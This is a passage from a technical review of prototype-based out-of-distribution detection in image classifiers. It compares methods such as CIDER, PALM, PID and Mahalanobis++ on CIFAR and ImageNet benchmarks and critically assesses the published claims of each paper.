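| Dataset | Known / unknown classes | Center Loss, learned | Center Loss, fixed | CAC, learned | CAC, fixed |
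|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 6 / 4 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6 / 4 | 93.7 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 76.3 | 78.6 | 79.1 | 80.3 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 / 10 | 83.1 | 85.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 / 50 | 84.8 | 86.3 | 86.5 | 87.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 / 180 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 77.2 |

Fixed centres did better than learned ones on all four datasets of animals and objects, by an average of 2.2 points for Center Loss and 0.85 for CAC. On digits the choice hardly mattered. Miller and colleagues suggest that photographs of one class vary so much that each batch of training images gives a noisy signal of where the centre should be. More classes should make this worse, because each batch then contains fewer images of each. On TinyImageNet, AUROC fell faster with learned centres as the number of known classes grew. Training with fixed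 centres also took about half as many passes through the data.

For CAC, fixed centres have only a small advantage over learned ones. They raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 1.2 points, while CAC's standard deviation between random choices of the known classes was 3.0 points. The comparison also isn't quite clean, because the version with learned centres needed an extra cross-entropy loss to train stably. The centres are fixed only during training. Classes that look alike drift away from their anchors, so Miller and colleagues then move each centre to the average position of the training images that the network classified correctly, and the detector uses these averages.

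### CIDER: averages that training pushes apart

Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use averages from the start and add a loss term to keep them apart. Their method, CIDER, begins with a probability model of a class. All embeddings have length 1, and those of class c follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of the bell curve. Its density at z is

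p(z) = Z(κ) exp(κ μ_c · z)

Here μ_c is the prototype, where the density peaks, κ sets how tightly the class clusters around it, and Z(κ) makes the total probability equal one. With κ = 0, the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere. With κ = 10, the density at the prototype is e⁵, or about 148, times the density 60 degrees away.

If all classes are equally common and share the same κ, the factor Z(κ) cancels, and the probability that z belongs to class c is

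exp(μ_c · z / τ) / Σ_j exp(μ_j · z / τ)

where τ = 1/κ is called the temperature. CIDER's compactness loss is the cross-entropy with these probabilities, which is the normalised softmax again, without a margin and with the scale s = 1/τ. CIDER uses τ = 0.1, so s = 10.

The trained network does not fit the von Mises-Fisher model that motivates the loss. CIDER's embeddings have 128 dimensions, and in that many dimensions a von Mises-Fisher distribution with κ = 10 is almost uniform, so the average cosine between an embedding and its prototype would be about 0.08. In a CIDER network trained on CIFAR-10, Ming and colleagues measured an angle of 21 degrees, a cosine of 0.93.

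The dispersion loss involves only the prototypes:

L_dis = (1/C) Σ_i log [ (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(μ_i · μ_j / τ) ]

For each of the C prototypes, CIDER's dispersion loss averages an exponential of the cosine with every other prototype. Close neighbours dominate this average, since a prototype 60 degrees away contributes 148 and one at right angles contributes 1. Minimising the loss therefore mostly pushes apart the classes that are closest together. The full CIDER loss is the dispersion loss plus twice the compactness loss.

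The prototypes themselves are moving averages. Each time the network embeds a training image of class c, the program updates that class's prototype:

μ_c ← normalise(α μ_c + (1 − α) z)

With α = 0.95, an embedding 60 degrees from its prototype turns the prototype by about 2.5 degrees. This update takes much less computation than averaging the whole training set again at every step. It also allows a loss on the prototypes to train the network, because each updated prototype contains a small share of the current embeddings, and the network can lower the dispersion loss by moving those embeddings.

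Ming and colleagues also tried learning the prototypes by gradient descent. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 17.65% with learned prototypes and 12.57% with moving averages. Together with the CAC results, this is modest evidence against learned prototypes.

The main test used a ResNet-34 trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with no outliers in training. CIDER's closest rivals were SSD+ and KNN+, which both train with a supervised contrastive loss. This loss uses no prototypes, and instead pulls together pairs of images from the same class and pushes other pairs apart. CIDER and KNN+ score an input by its similarity to nearby training embeddings, while SSD+ uses Mahalanobis distance. CIDER's prototypes therefore affect the score only by shaping the embedding space. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, with the average FPR95 in the last row.

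| Outliers | SSD+ | KNN+ | CIDER without dispersion loss | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.19 | 92.78 | 91.33 | 97.83 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 79.90 | 77.58 | 79.63 | 74.87 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 85.18 | 89.30 | 85.75 | 92.79 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 84.08 | 82.69 | 84.45 | 88.94 |
| Textures | 86.18 | 88.35 | 87.21 | 92.26 |
| Average AUROC | 85.90 | 86.14 | 85.67 | 89.34 |
| Average FPR95 | 67.16 | 60.22 | not given | 40.85 |

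CIDER accepted 40.85% of the outliers on average (FPR95), against 60.22% for KNN+, and raised the average AUROC from 86.14% to 89.34%. This was one of CIDER's better runs, and over three runs its FPR95 averaged 44.43% and its AUROC 88.16%.

The gain came from the dispersion loss, since CIDER without it did no better than KNN+. But the same loss made the result on Places365 almost five points worse, leaving CIDER behind both competing methods. It barely changed classification accuracy on known images, which went from 75.25% to 76.05%. The dispersion loss failed on its own, with an accuracy of 2% and an AUROC of 54%, because only the compactness loss ties images to their prototypes.

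Ming and colleagues also measured angles in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how much farther outliers lay from their nearest prototype than known images did, averaged over five outlier datasets.

| Training loss | Between prototypes | Image to own prototype | Extra angle for outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| Supervised contrastive (SSD+) | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
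| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

CIDER spread the classes much further apart than SSD+ but made them only slightly tighter, and the outliers moved away from the prototypes. Yet average AUROC on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, at 97.38% for SSD+ and 97.26% for CIDER. The average angle between outliers and prototypes can grow because outliers that were already easy to reject move even further away, but AUROC improves only if the outliers that overlap with known images move too.

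### How far apart can prototypes be?

There is a limit to spreading, and it follows from adding up the prototypes. If C prototypes all have length 1, the squared length of their sum is

‖μ₁ + … + μ_C‖² = C + Σ_{i≠j} μ_i · μ_j

This cannot be negative, so the double sum is at least −C. It has C(C − 1) terms, which makes the average cosine between two prototypes at least −1/(C − 1). The closest pair has a cosine at least as large as the average, so the angle between them is at most

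arccos(−1/(C − 1))

All pairs can reach this angle at once if the space has at least C − 1 dimensions. The limit is 180 degrees for two classes, 120 for three, 96.4 for 10 and 90.6 for 100. The three prototypes in the opening worked example, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, were already as far apart as possible.

Optimising the positions of 100 class prototypes in 128 dimensions adds little to their average spacing, because random directions are already 90 degrees apart on average. It can still separate the closest pairs, since the closest two of 100 random directions are typically only about 70 degrees apart. If there are more than twice as many classes as dimensions, some pair of prototypes must be less than 90 degrees apart, however they are placed.

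The equally spaced arrangement has a name, the simplex equiangular tight frame. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving from Unknown to Known*, compute it for K classes as

M = √(K/(K − 1)) U (I − (1/K) 1 1ᵀ)

The columns of M are the prototypes, I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones, and U is a random matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1. The formula starts with one coordinate axis per class, subtracts the average of all the axes, scales the results to length 1 and rotates them. CAC's centres form the same figure before the subtraction, so they are all the same distance apart.

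An ordinary classifier may move towards this arrangement without a dispersion loss. Yang and colleagues credit Papyan and colleagues with discovering neural collapse, in which the final embeddings of each class collapse to a single point after training and these points form an equiangular tight frame. If the collapse were complete, on new images as well as training images, a dispersion loss would add nothing. The cross-entropy network in the table of angles was well short of that, with prototypes 67 degrees apart against a limit of 96. The two figures are not strictly comparable, however, because neural collapse concerns training images and measures directions from the average of all classes, not from the origin.

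Neural collapse also describes only the known classes, and where unknown classes land may depend on the other terms in the loss. Yang and colleagues study systems that learn new classes over time, and reserve spare prototypes for classes still to come. They argue that if the loss pushes known classes away from the spare prototypes, unknown classes tend to fall into the narrow gaps between the known ones. Their own loss leaves the spare prototypes out, and unknown classes then tend to spread over the open space opposite the known prototypes. Their illustration uses only two known classes in a plane, so it may not carry over to 100 classes in 128 dimensions.

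### Does wider spacing catch more outliers?

It does if the outliers lie between the known classes. Ming and colleagues assume they do, and give the example of a fox that lands between the cats and the dogs. The table shows an outlier's highest cosine with any prototype, for three positions of the outlier.

| Angle between prototypes | Outlier midway | Outlier 20° from one prototype | Outlier on a prototype |
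|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.866 | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| 90° | 0.707 | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| 96.4° | 0.667 | 0.940 | 1.000 |

At a threshold of 0.8, moving the prototypes from 60 to 90 degrees apart is enough to reject an outlier midway between them, but outliers on or near a prototype are still accepted.

A theorem published in 2025 seems to promise more. Zou, Wan and colleagues, in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, state that for any distance-based score

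FPR ∝ r_n / r_o

Here r_n is the average distance from a known embedding to its own prototype, and r_o is the average distance between prototypes. Doubling the distance between prototypes would therefore halve the share of outliers accepted.

The statement sets no condition on where the outliers lie, and it cannot be true without one. The spacing between prototypes makes no difference if every outlier lands on a prototype, because the system accepts them all, or if every outlier is at right angles to all the prototypes, because a cosine threshold of 0.5 rejects them all.

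A rule of this form holds for outliers spread evenly along the arc between two prototypes. If the prototypes are an angle φ apart and the system accepts everything within an angle ρ of either, it accepts a fraction 2ρ/φ of these outliers. With ρ = 20 degrees, that is 67% when the prototypes are 60 degrees apart and 44% when they are 90 degrees apart. The theorem is best read as a claim about such outliers.

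The theorem also uses an unusual threshold. To reject at most a share α of known inputs, Zou and colleagues set it 1/√α standard deviations below the mean score, which is 4.5 standard deviations for α = 5%. They call this the maximum threshold for a given α. If the scores followed a bell curve, a threshold 1.6 standard deviations below the mean would reject 5%. The theorem's threshold rejects at most a share α of known inputs for any distribution of scores, but it can accept far more outliers than the threshold used for FPR95.

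Measurements give mixed support to the idea that outliers lie between classes. In the CIDER network trained on CIFAR-10, outliers were on average a little over 60 degrees from their nearest prototype. The midpoint between two prototypes 87.5 degrees apart is about 44 degrees from each, so the typical outlier was further from its nearest prototype than such a midpoint would be. It was about as far away as a point equally close to five prototypes at right angles to each other.

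Places365 may be different because its photographs of scenes could easily fall near the prototypes of CIFAR-100 classes such as forest, mountain and road. Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise attribute the poor results of all methods on Places365 to its similarity to the known images. This similarity would explain why the dispersion loss did not help on Places365, but not why it made detection worse.

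Zou and colleagues also built a detector, Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding (DHE), whose prototypes are as far apart as possible. Before training the network, they start from the class averages and adjust the prototypes until every pair has a cosine close to −1/(C − 1), then keep them fixed. The team justifies this target by saying that only equal spacing maximises the sum of squared distances between prototypes, but any prototypes that add up to zero reach the same maximum. For example, four prototypes reach it when two point one way and two point the opposite way, even though the prototypes in each pair then coincide. DHE avoids such overlap because its loss penalises every pair that misses the target angle.

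On CIFAR-100, DHE had an average FPR95 of 43.52% and an AUROC of 87.82%. The DHE team's rerun of CIDER had 48.89% and 87.39%, but the three-run averages in the CIDER paper, 44.43% and 88.16%, are about as good as DHE's. So it is unclear whether fixing the prototypes at the limit works better than updating them with moving averages, as CIDER does.

DHE may still be faster to train. Zou and colleagues measured 50 seconds per pass through the data for both DHE and the supervised contrastive loss, and 131 for CIDER. Lu and colleagues, on different hardware, measured 24 seconds for CIDER and 19 for the contrastive loss. Much of CIDER's apparent slowness may therefore come from the implementation.

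### When one prototype is not enough

So far each class has had one prototype, but the members of a class can look very different. Suppose a network embeds the front views of buses 80 degrees away from the side views. A single prototype halfway between them is 40 degrees from both, so the threshold must be no higher than cos 40° = 0.766 to accept them. An outlier that lands on that prototype scores 1. With one prototype for each view, the buses score close to 1 and the same outlier scores 0.766. Training with a single prototype would push the two views toward each other, and the network might then discard details that could also reveal outliers.

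PALM, the method of Lu and colleagues, gives every class six prototypes. The density of a class becomes a weighted sum of von Mises-Fisher distributions:

p(z) = Σ_k w_k Z(κ) exp(κ p_k · z)

Here p_k is the k-th prototype of the class, and the weight w_k is how strongly the program assigns the image to it. The program computes new weights for every batch from the cosines between the images and the prototypes of their class. It then rescales them repeatedly with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm until the total weight is equal across images and equal across prototypes. Without this rescaling, the program might assign all the images of a class to one prototype.

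For example, image A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.7 with two prototypes, and image B has 0.8 and 0.7, so both are closer to the first prototype. After balancing with PALM's settings, 73% of A's weight is on the first prototype and 73% of B's is on the second. The program then drops the smallest of each image's six weights.

The main loss is the cross-entropy under this mixture. A second loss pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The prototypes are again moving averages, in which each image counts according to its weights.

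On CIFAR-100, PALM reached an average FPR95 of 28.02% and an AUROC of 93.82%, compared with 40.85% and 89.34% for CIDER. PALM's averages over three runs were 31.34% and 93.02%. The largest gain was on Places365, where the AUROC rose from 74.87% to 84.72%. PALM normally scores by Mahalanobis distance, but it still reached 30.23% and 92.09% with CIDER's nearest-neighbour score, so the choice of score explains little of the difference. Without the loss between prototypes, FPR95 was 33.77%. Lu and colleagues also found that one prototype per class gave worse results than several.

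Other settings matter at least as much as the number of prototypes. With a temperature of 0.05 instead of 0.1, PALM's FPR95 rose from 28.02% to 49.70%, and with 0.2 it rose to 52.88%. Both increases are larger than PALM's improvement over CIDER. The value of 0.1 may come from CIDER, which used it first. But if Lu and colleagues chose it because of these results, they tuned the detector on the test datasets, which therefore count as seen outliers.

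Extra prototypes also helped little when the known classes were easier or the outliers were more similar to them. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, PALM had a slightly better average AUROC than CIDER (97.57% against 97.26%) but a worse FPR95 (14.96% against 13.01%). With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, a pair that is hard to tell apart, PALM's AUROC was 72.28%, lower than the 76.30% from plain softmax confidence.

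### Choosing the number for each class

Six prototypes may be too many for apples and too few for a more varied class. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained PALM on CIFAR-100 and looked for prototypes of different classes that nearly coincide, with a cosine above 0.99 (an angle below about 8 degrees). They counted 55 among the 600 prototypes. These collisions mostly involved similar-looking classes, such as leopard and tiger, rose and tulip, or bus and train.

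Their method, APEX, chooses the number of prototypes for each class before training. It passes the training images through DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, and fits each class's features with mixtures of different numbers of bell-shaped clusters. It then selects the number k with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

BIC(k) = N(k) ln n − 2 ln L(k)

N(k) is the number of parameters in the mixture, n is the number of images in the class, and L(k) is the likelihood of the features under the best fit. Adding clusters always allows a better fit but also raises the penalty N(k) ln n.

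The penalty can be large. If the features have 384 dimensions and each cluster has its own centre and its own spread in every dimension, one more cluster adds 769 parameters. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the penalty rises by 769 × ln 500, or about 4,780. The extra cluster is worth adding only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than half that amount, which is about 4.8 per training image.

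The researchers compared these numbers with three alternatives: six prototypes for every class, random numbers, and the BIC numbers shuffled among the classes.

| Prototypes per class | FPR95 | AUROC | Colliding prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six for every class (PALM) | 33.41% | 92.47% | 55 |
| Random numbers | 32.74% | 91.79% | 25 |
| BIC numbers, shuffled | 30.81% | 92.41% | 18 |
| BIC numbers | 30.10% | 92.60% | 0 |

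The researchers' table suggests that matching the number of prototypes to each class is not the key to the method, although they conclude that it is. Shuffling the numbers gave most classes the wrong one, but kept 2.6 points of the 3.3-point improvement in FPR95. The remaining 0.7 points are less than the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.3.

Removing collisions does not seem to be what matters either. Random numbers of prototypes more than halved the collisions but lowered the AUROC. With the numbers chosen by BIC, no pair met the criterion for a collision, yet the closest prototypes of different classes were still only about 9 degrees apart.

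The full version of APEX also adjusts the score for how tight and well separated each class's prototypes are. This lowered FPR95 to 29.32% and raised AUROC to 92.91%. These results are better than those of the PALM network that the APEX team trained, but worse than the single run that Lu and colleagues published and close to their three-run average.

*How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, PID (prototype birth and death), which changes the number of prototypes during training. For 50 passes through the data, PID splits any prototype whose images vary more than twice as much as usual for its class. For the next 50, it removes prototypes that are too close to another class. A prototype stays only if the nearest prototype of another class is at least 2.5 times as far away as the nearest one of its own class. Distance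 here is one minus the cosine similarity.

On CIFAR-100, the total number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168, an average of fewer than two per class. If every class kept at least one prototype, at least 32 of the 100 classes ended with exactly one. Yet PID had the best average results of all the methods described here, with an FPR95 of 25.27% and an AUROC of 93.93%. A class may therefore need several prototypes while the network is learning but only one or two at the end.

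That result is sensitive to the threshold for splitting prototypes. Splitting at 1.9 times the usual variation, instead of 2.0, raised FPR95 to 36.70%, and splitting at 2.1 times raised it to 38.56%. Both are worse than PALM's 33.41% in the same study. Because the optimum is so narrow, the setting may suit these five outlier datasets in particular.

PID performed poorly on outliers that closely resemble known classes. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, its AUROC was 67.71%, lower than PALM's and almost nine points below that of plain softmax confidence.

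## How is a test input scored against the prototypes?

The score and the training loss are separate choices. CIDER, for example, trains with prototypes but scores an input using its nearest training embeddings. The scores described here need only a trained network and in-distribution examples.

### Three basic scores

The simplest score, used in the opening worked example, is the input's highest cosine similarity to any prototype. It assumes that all classes are equally wide and spread equally in every direction. An input 20 degrees from its nearest prototype scores 0.94, regardless of the prototype's class or the input's direction from it.

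Treating all classes as equally wide is crude, but the width of each class is hard to estimate from few examples. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared several scores on a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, using five training embeddings per class. A score that gave each class its own width had an AUROC of 73.2%. Giving all classes the same width raised it to 87.1%. Also replacing the five embeddings with their average raised it to 90.2%, and the resulting score ranks inputs exactly as the cosine does.

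The Mahalanobis distance takes the shape of the classes into account. It measures how far an embedding z is from a class mean μ_c relative to how much the training embeddings vary in that direction:

D_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

S = (1/N) Σ_i (z_i − μ_{y_i})(z_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ

Here S is the covariance matrix of all N training embeddings, computed after subtracting each embedding's class mean. The detector rejects an input if its smallest D_c is too large. This score is based on the assumption that the embeddings in each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. The classes share one matrix partly because there is too little data to estimate a separate one for each. A covariance matrix in 1,024 dimensions has more than half a million separate entries, and ImageNet has only about a thousand images per class.

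The nearest-neighbour score drops the assumption about shape. In the version that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, introduced, the detector scales all embeddings to length 1 and finds the distance r_k from the input to its k-th nearest training embedding. For vectors of length 1,

r_k² = 2 − 2 cos(z, z_(k))

so ranking inputs by this distance is the same as ranking them by their cosine similarity to the k-th nearest training embedding z_(k). The score assumes only that outliers land where training embeddings are sparse. It can cope with the buses of the previous section, whose front and side views lay 80 degrees apart, because an outlier halfway between the two views has no close neighbours.

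The detector needs to store only some of the training embeddings. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 38.5% using the full training set with k = 1,000, and 39.2% using a random 1% of it with k = 10.

A statistical test on their embeddings rejected the bell-curve assumption for every class. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a supervised contrastive loss, the nearest-neighbour score did much better than the Mahalanobis distance, with an FPR95 of 38.5% against 63.2%. On average, this ranking was reversed across the 44 ImageNet networks that Müller and Hein (2025) tested in *Mahalanobis++*, where the mean FPR95 was 48.9% for nearest neighbours and 42.5% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

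### How cosine and Mahalanobis distance can disagree

Suppose a class has its prototype at (10, 0) and the covariance matrix is

S = [1 0; 0 9]

The embeddings of the class then have a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 3 along the second. The table compares two inputs.

| Input | Embedding | Cosine | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 3) | 0.958 | 3 | 1 |
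| B | (8, 0) | 1.000 | 2 | 4 |

B is more ID-like than A by cosine and straight-line distance, but less ID-like by Mahalanobis distance. A is one standard deviation from the prototype, along an axis on which the class varies a lot, while B is two standard deviations away, along an axis on which the class varies little. The cosine doesn't reflect B's deviation because B points in exactly the same direction as the prototype and differs from it only in length.

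### When the length of an embedding helps

Two embeddings of length 10 and 2 can each lie 20 degrees away from a prototype of length 1. Both then have a cosine of 0.94 with the prototype, but their inner products with it are 9.4 and 1.9. If unknown inputs tend to have shorter embeddings, as Dhamija and colleagues observed, only the inner product could separate these two inputs.

Noh, Jeong and Lee, in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, use the length as a signal of its own. They train a classifier with the normalised softmax and compute

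score = ‖z‖ / MD

where MD is the product of the smallest Mahalanobis distances at several layers of the network. A long embedding raises the score, and a large distance lowers it.

Their theoretical argument for using length is weak. They write the cosine logit as a fraction with ‖z‖ in the denominator, and the probability of a class, given that the input is ID, as a fraction with the probability of being ID in the denominator. From this they infer that ‖z‖ is proportional to the probability of being ID, but two proportional fractions need not have proportional denominators. The loss also depends only on the direction of z, so any information in its length is a by-product of training.

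The measurements are more convincing. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the lengths for known images and for photographs of house numbers overlapped heavily after ordinary training and very little after training with the cosine loss. When Noh and colleagues blended the two kinds of image, the average length fell as the house number's share of the blend grew. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the full score had an average FPR95 of 1.5%, compared with 3.6% for the best competing method, which uses correlations between features. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 9.0% and 11.2%.

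These results are for the combined score, so they do not show how much of the gain came from length. The outliers (house numbers, scenes and small ImageNet pictures) were also fairly easy to detect. When CIFAR-100 supplied the known classes, Noh and colleagues did not test outliers from CIFAR-10, which are much harder.

### The case for removing length

Müller and Hein instead recommend their method, Mahalanobis++, which divides every embedding by its length before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distances.

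The argument assumes that the embeddings form Gaussian clouds. In a high-dimensional space, all the points in such a cloud have nearly the same length. For example, if 1,024 coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1, the length is about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. In many real networks, embedding lengths vary much more than they would under the fitted Gaussians, both between classes and within them.

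Müller and Hein found that in SwinV2-B, an image transformer, inputs with longer embeddings got larger Mahalanobis distances, whether or not they were in-distribution. Many outliers had short embeddings, so the detector accepted them. Detection improved when the researchers lengthened the outliers' embeddings and got worse when they shortened them.

This also explains why images that should be easy to reject, such as plain black or single-colour squares, are sometimes accepted. Such images often produce weak activations and therefore short embeddings. On SwinV2, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed 10 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images by accepting at least 10% of them, while Mahalanobis++ failed none.

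The table shows the FPR95 in per cent, averaged over five outlier datasets, for a few of the 44 networks and for all 44.

| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 41.6 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 27.8 | 18.8 | 30.8 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive loss | 95.5 | 44.5 | 47.0 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 49.5 | 52.0 | 67.8 |
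| ViT-L16, "augreg" training | 21.0 | 23.9 | 50.6 |
| Average of 44 networks | 42.5 | 34.9 | 48.9 |

Normalising improved the Mahalanobis distance on 41 of the 44 networks, and the normalised version, Mahalanobis++, beat nearest neighbours on all 44. Mahalanobis++ and nearest neighbours both ignore length, so the advantage of Mahalanobis++ must come from the covariance matrix. Two inputs on a sphere can both be 20 degrees from a prototype, and so have equal cosines, but lie in different directions from it. If the class has a standard deviation of 0.2 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, the sideways shift adds 2.9 to the first input's squared Mahalanobis distance and 11.7 to the second's.

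Two of the three exceptions are vision transformers trained with "augreg", a particular mix of data augmentation and regularisation. The lengths of their feature vectors already varied about as much as the bell-curve model predicts, so there was no mismatch for normalising to correct, and it worsened FPR95 by almost three points.

### Why both can be right

Noh and colleagues also normalise the embeddings. They found that Mahalanobis distances at the last layer separated known and unknown inputs poorly until they divided the embeddings by their length. They then added length back as a separate factor, with a fixed rule that longer embeddings are more ID-like. Their treatment of length differs from that of Müller and Hein, who removed it from the distance.

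An embedding's length can carry useful information and still make straight-line distance misleading. Suppose a training embedding has length 10. A known input, also of length 10, lies 70 degrees from it, and an outlier of length 2 lies 85 degrees from it. The straight-line distances are 11.5 for the known input and 10.0 for the outlier. The outlier's short length is a warning sign, but it also reduces the distance enough to make the outlier look closer. After normalisation, the distances are 1.15 and 1.35, so the known input is correctly ranked as closer.

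Sun and colleagues found that known images had longer embeddings than outliers in their contrastive ResNet-50, so length carried information. Yet normalising the embeddings lowered the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score by 61 percentage points.

A separate length factor helps only if outliers have shorter embeddings, and Müller and Hein warn that this does not hold for every network. ID data alone does not show how long the embeddings of outliers will be. The evidence for using length comes from networks trained with a cosine loss on small images. Removing length by normalising is supported by results from a wide range of ImageNet networks, and is the safer choice when a network's training history is unknown.

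### Measuring angles to decision boundaries

Demirel, Fumero and Locatello (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles*, measure a different angle. Their score, ORA, uses the boundaries between the predicted class and each other class, on which the two classes have equal logits. It also uses the average μ of all ID embeddings, regardless of class. For each boundary, the program finds the point z_b on the boundary that is closest to the embedding z, and computes the angle between the two as seen from μ:

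θ = arccos [ (z − μ) · (z_b − μ) / (‖z − μ‖ ‖z_b − μ‖) ]

The score is the largest of these angles. For example, suppose μ is at the origin and the boundary is the vertical axis. An input at (3, 1) has its closest boundary point at (0, 1), and the angle is 71.6 degrees. An input at (0.5, 1) has the same boundary point but an angle of only 26.6 degrees. The assumption is that outliers lie closer to the boundaries because they lack the strong features of any class.

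Multiplying every embedding in the network by the same factor leaves all the angles unchanged, so ORA scores from different networks can be added directly. The score still depends on the length of a single embedding, because moving one input directly away from μ changes its angle to any boundary that does not pass through μ.

Demirel and colleagues tested ORA on nine ImageNet networks, using images of plants and animals, scenes, and textures as outliers. ORA's average FPR95 was 38.3%. The cosine to the nearest class mean came second at 41.5%, and nearest neighbours had 52.4%. They write that ORA was best on five of the nine networks and always in the top three, but in their table it is best on four and fifth on two, Swin and EVA. The cosine score beat it on three networks.

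ORA's gain depends on using the angle to the furthest boundary, which measures how clearly an input differs from the class it resembles least. On the contrastive ResNet-50, ORA had an FPR95 of 25.0%. Averaging the angles over all boundaries gave 32.8%, the same as fDBD, an earlier score based on distances to the boundaries. Using the smallest angle gave 79.2%.

ORA was much weaker on near-OOD inputs, which are outliers that closely resemble ImageNet classes. On two datasets of such outliers, its average FPR95 ranged from 57% to 77% depending on the network. Demirel and colleagues note that scores using a separate mean for each class tend to do better on these outliers, which supports using prototypes.

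### Does moving towards a prototype improve the ranking?

Much of the case for prototypes rests on the idea that detection should improve if known inputs are pulled close to a prototype. Wang and Xiao tested a direct version of this idea by letting each test embedding from a trained network move towards the known classes. They scored each input by its highest similarity to a class along the path, so movement could raise the score but never lower it.

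A higher score for every input does not guarantee a higher AUROC, because AUROC depends on the order of ID inputs and outliers. Suppose an ID input scores 0.80 and an outlier 0.75. If movement raises them to 0.90 and 0.93, both have come closer to a known class, but the pair is now in the wrong order. Leaving ties aside, Wang and Xiao write the change as

change in AUROC = P(corrected) − P(spoiled)

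A corrected pair goes from the wrong order to the right one, and a spoiled pair does the reverse. When the scores move only slightly, only pairs with nearly equal scores can switch order, so the average change over all pairs may have the opposite sign to the change in AUROC. There is also a proof that no fixed adjustment of the scores can help in every case. An adjustment that reverses even one pair of inputs lowers the AUROC for some choice of ID data and outliers.

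The first experiment moved the embedding toward all the candidate classes at once. Even with the number of steps that worked best on the test data, this raised AUROC by only 0.1 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet. On the full ImageNet, it lowered AUROC by at least 1.6 points for near-OOD inputs and 3.1 points for far-OOD inputs.

One possible reason is that other classes can pull an embedding away from its nearest class. Wang and Xiao therefore tried a version in which only the nearest class pulls. They chose its settings on part of the ImageNet validation data, and on the rest it raised the AUROC from 71.8% to 72.9%. With the same settings, it lowered the AUROC by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on the smaller ImageNet. The AUROC fell in all nine runs, and each time the new version spoiled more pairs than it corrected. None of the 20,205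 paths they checked ended at a different class, so the outliers did not need to switch classes to overtake ID inputs.

A separate test supports the point about nearly equal scores. Wang and Xiao moved embeddings slightly away from their nearest prototype and recorded how the scores changed. Among the 5% of pairs with the closest scores, the average change had the same sign as the change in AUROC in 14 of 15 runs. The average over all pairs wrongly predicted an improvement on the other three datasets, where the mean AUROC fell. But the changes were tiny, at most about 0.2 points on average.

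The experiments moved embeddings after training, so they do not rule out that training for compactness helps. Training may pull known inputs in faster than unknown ones. But a measured gain in compactness is not evidence of better detection until someone has checked what happened to the outliers with similar scores.

### Scores from several layers

Every network computes many intermediate vectors before the final embedding, and these may contain information that the last layer has discarded. In *Prototype Fusion*, Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) apply the maximum cosine score at three depths. They take the outputs of the last three stages of a convolutional network, average each one over the positions in the image, and scale it to length 1. Each stage has its own set of class prototypes. The final score is the average over stages of the highest cosine at each stage:

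s(x) = (1/3) Σ_ℓ max_c cos(z_ℓ(x), p_{ℓ,c})

Equal weights worked better than favouring any one stage, and the three stages together beat the last stage alone on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. 5% to 10% of the training data is enough for good prototypes.

Where the gain appears depends on the outliers. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for plain softmax confidence and for Prototype Fusion.

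| Network and known classes | Outliers | Softmax confidence | Prototype Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.8 | 87.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 93.6 | 98.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.6 | 74.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 72.9 | 95.5 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.8 | 88.3 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 93.5 | 98.7 |
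| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.7 | 67.6 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 79.8 | 96.3 |

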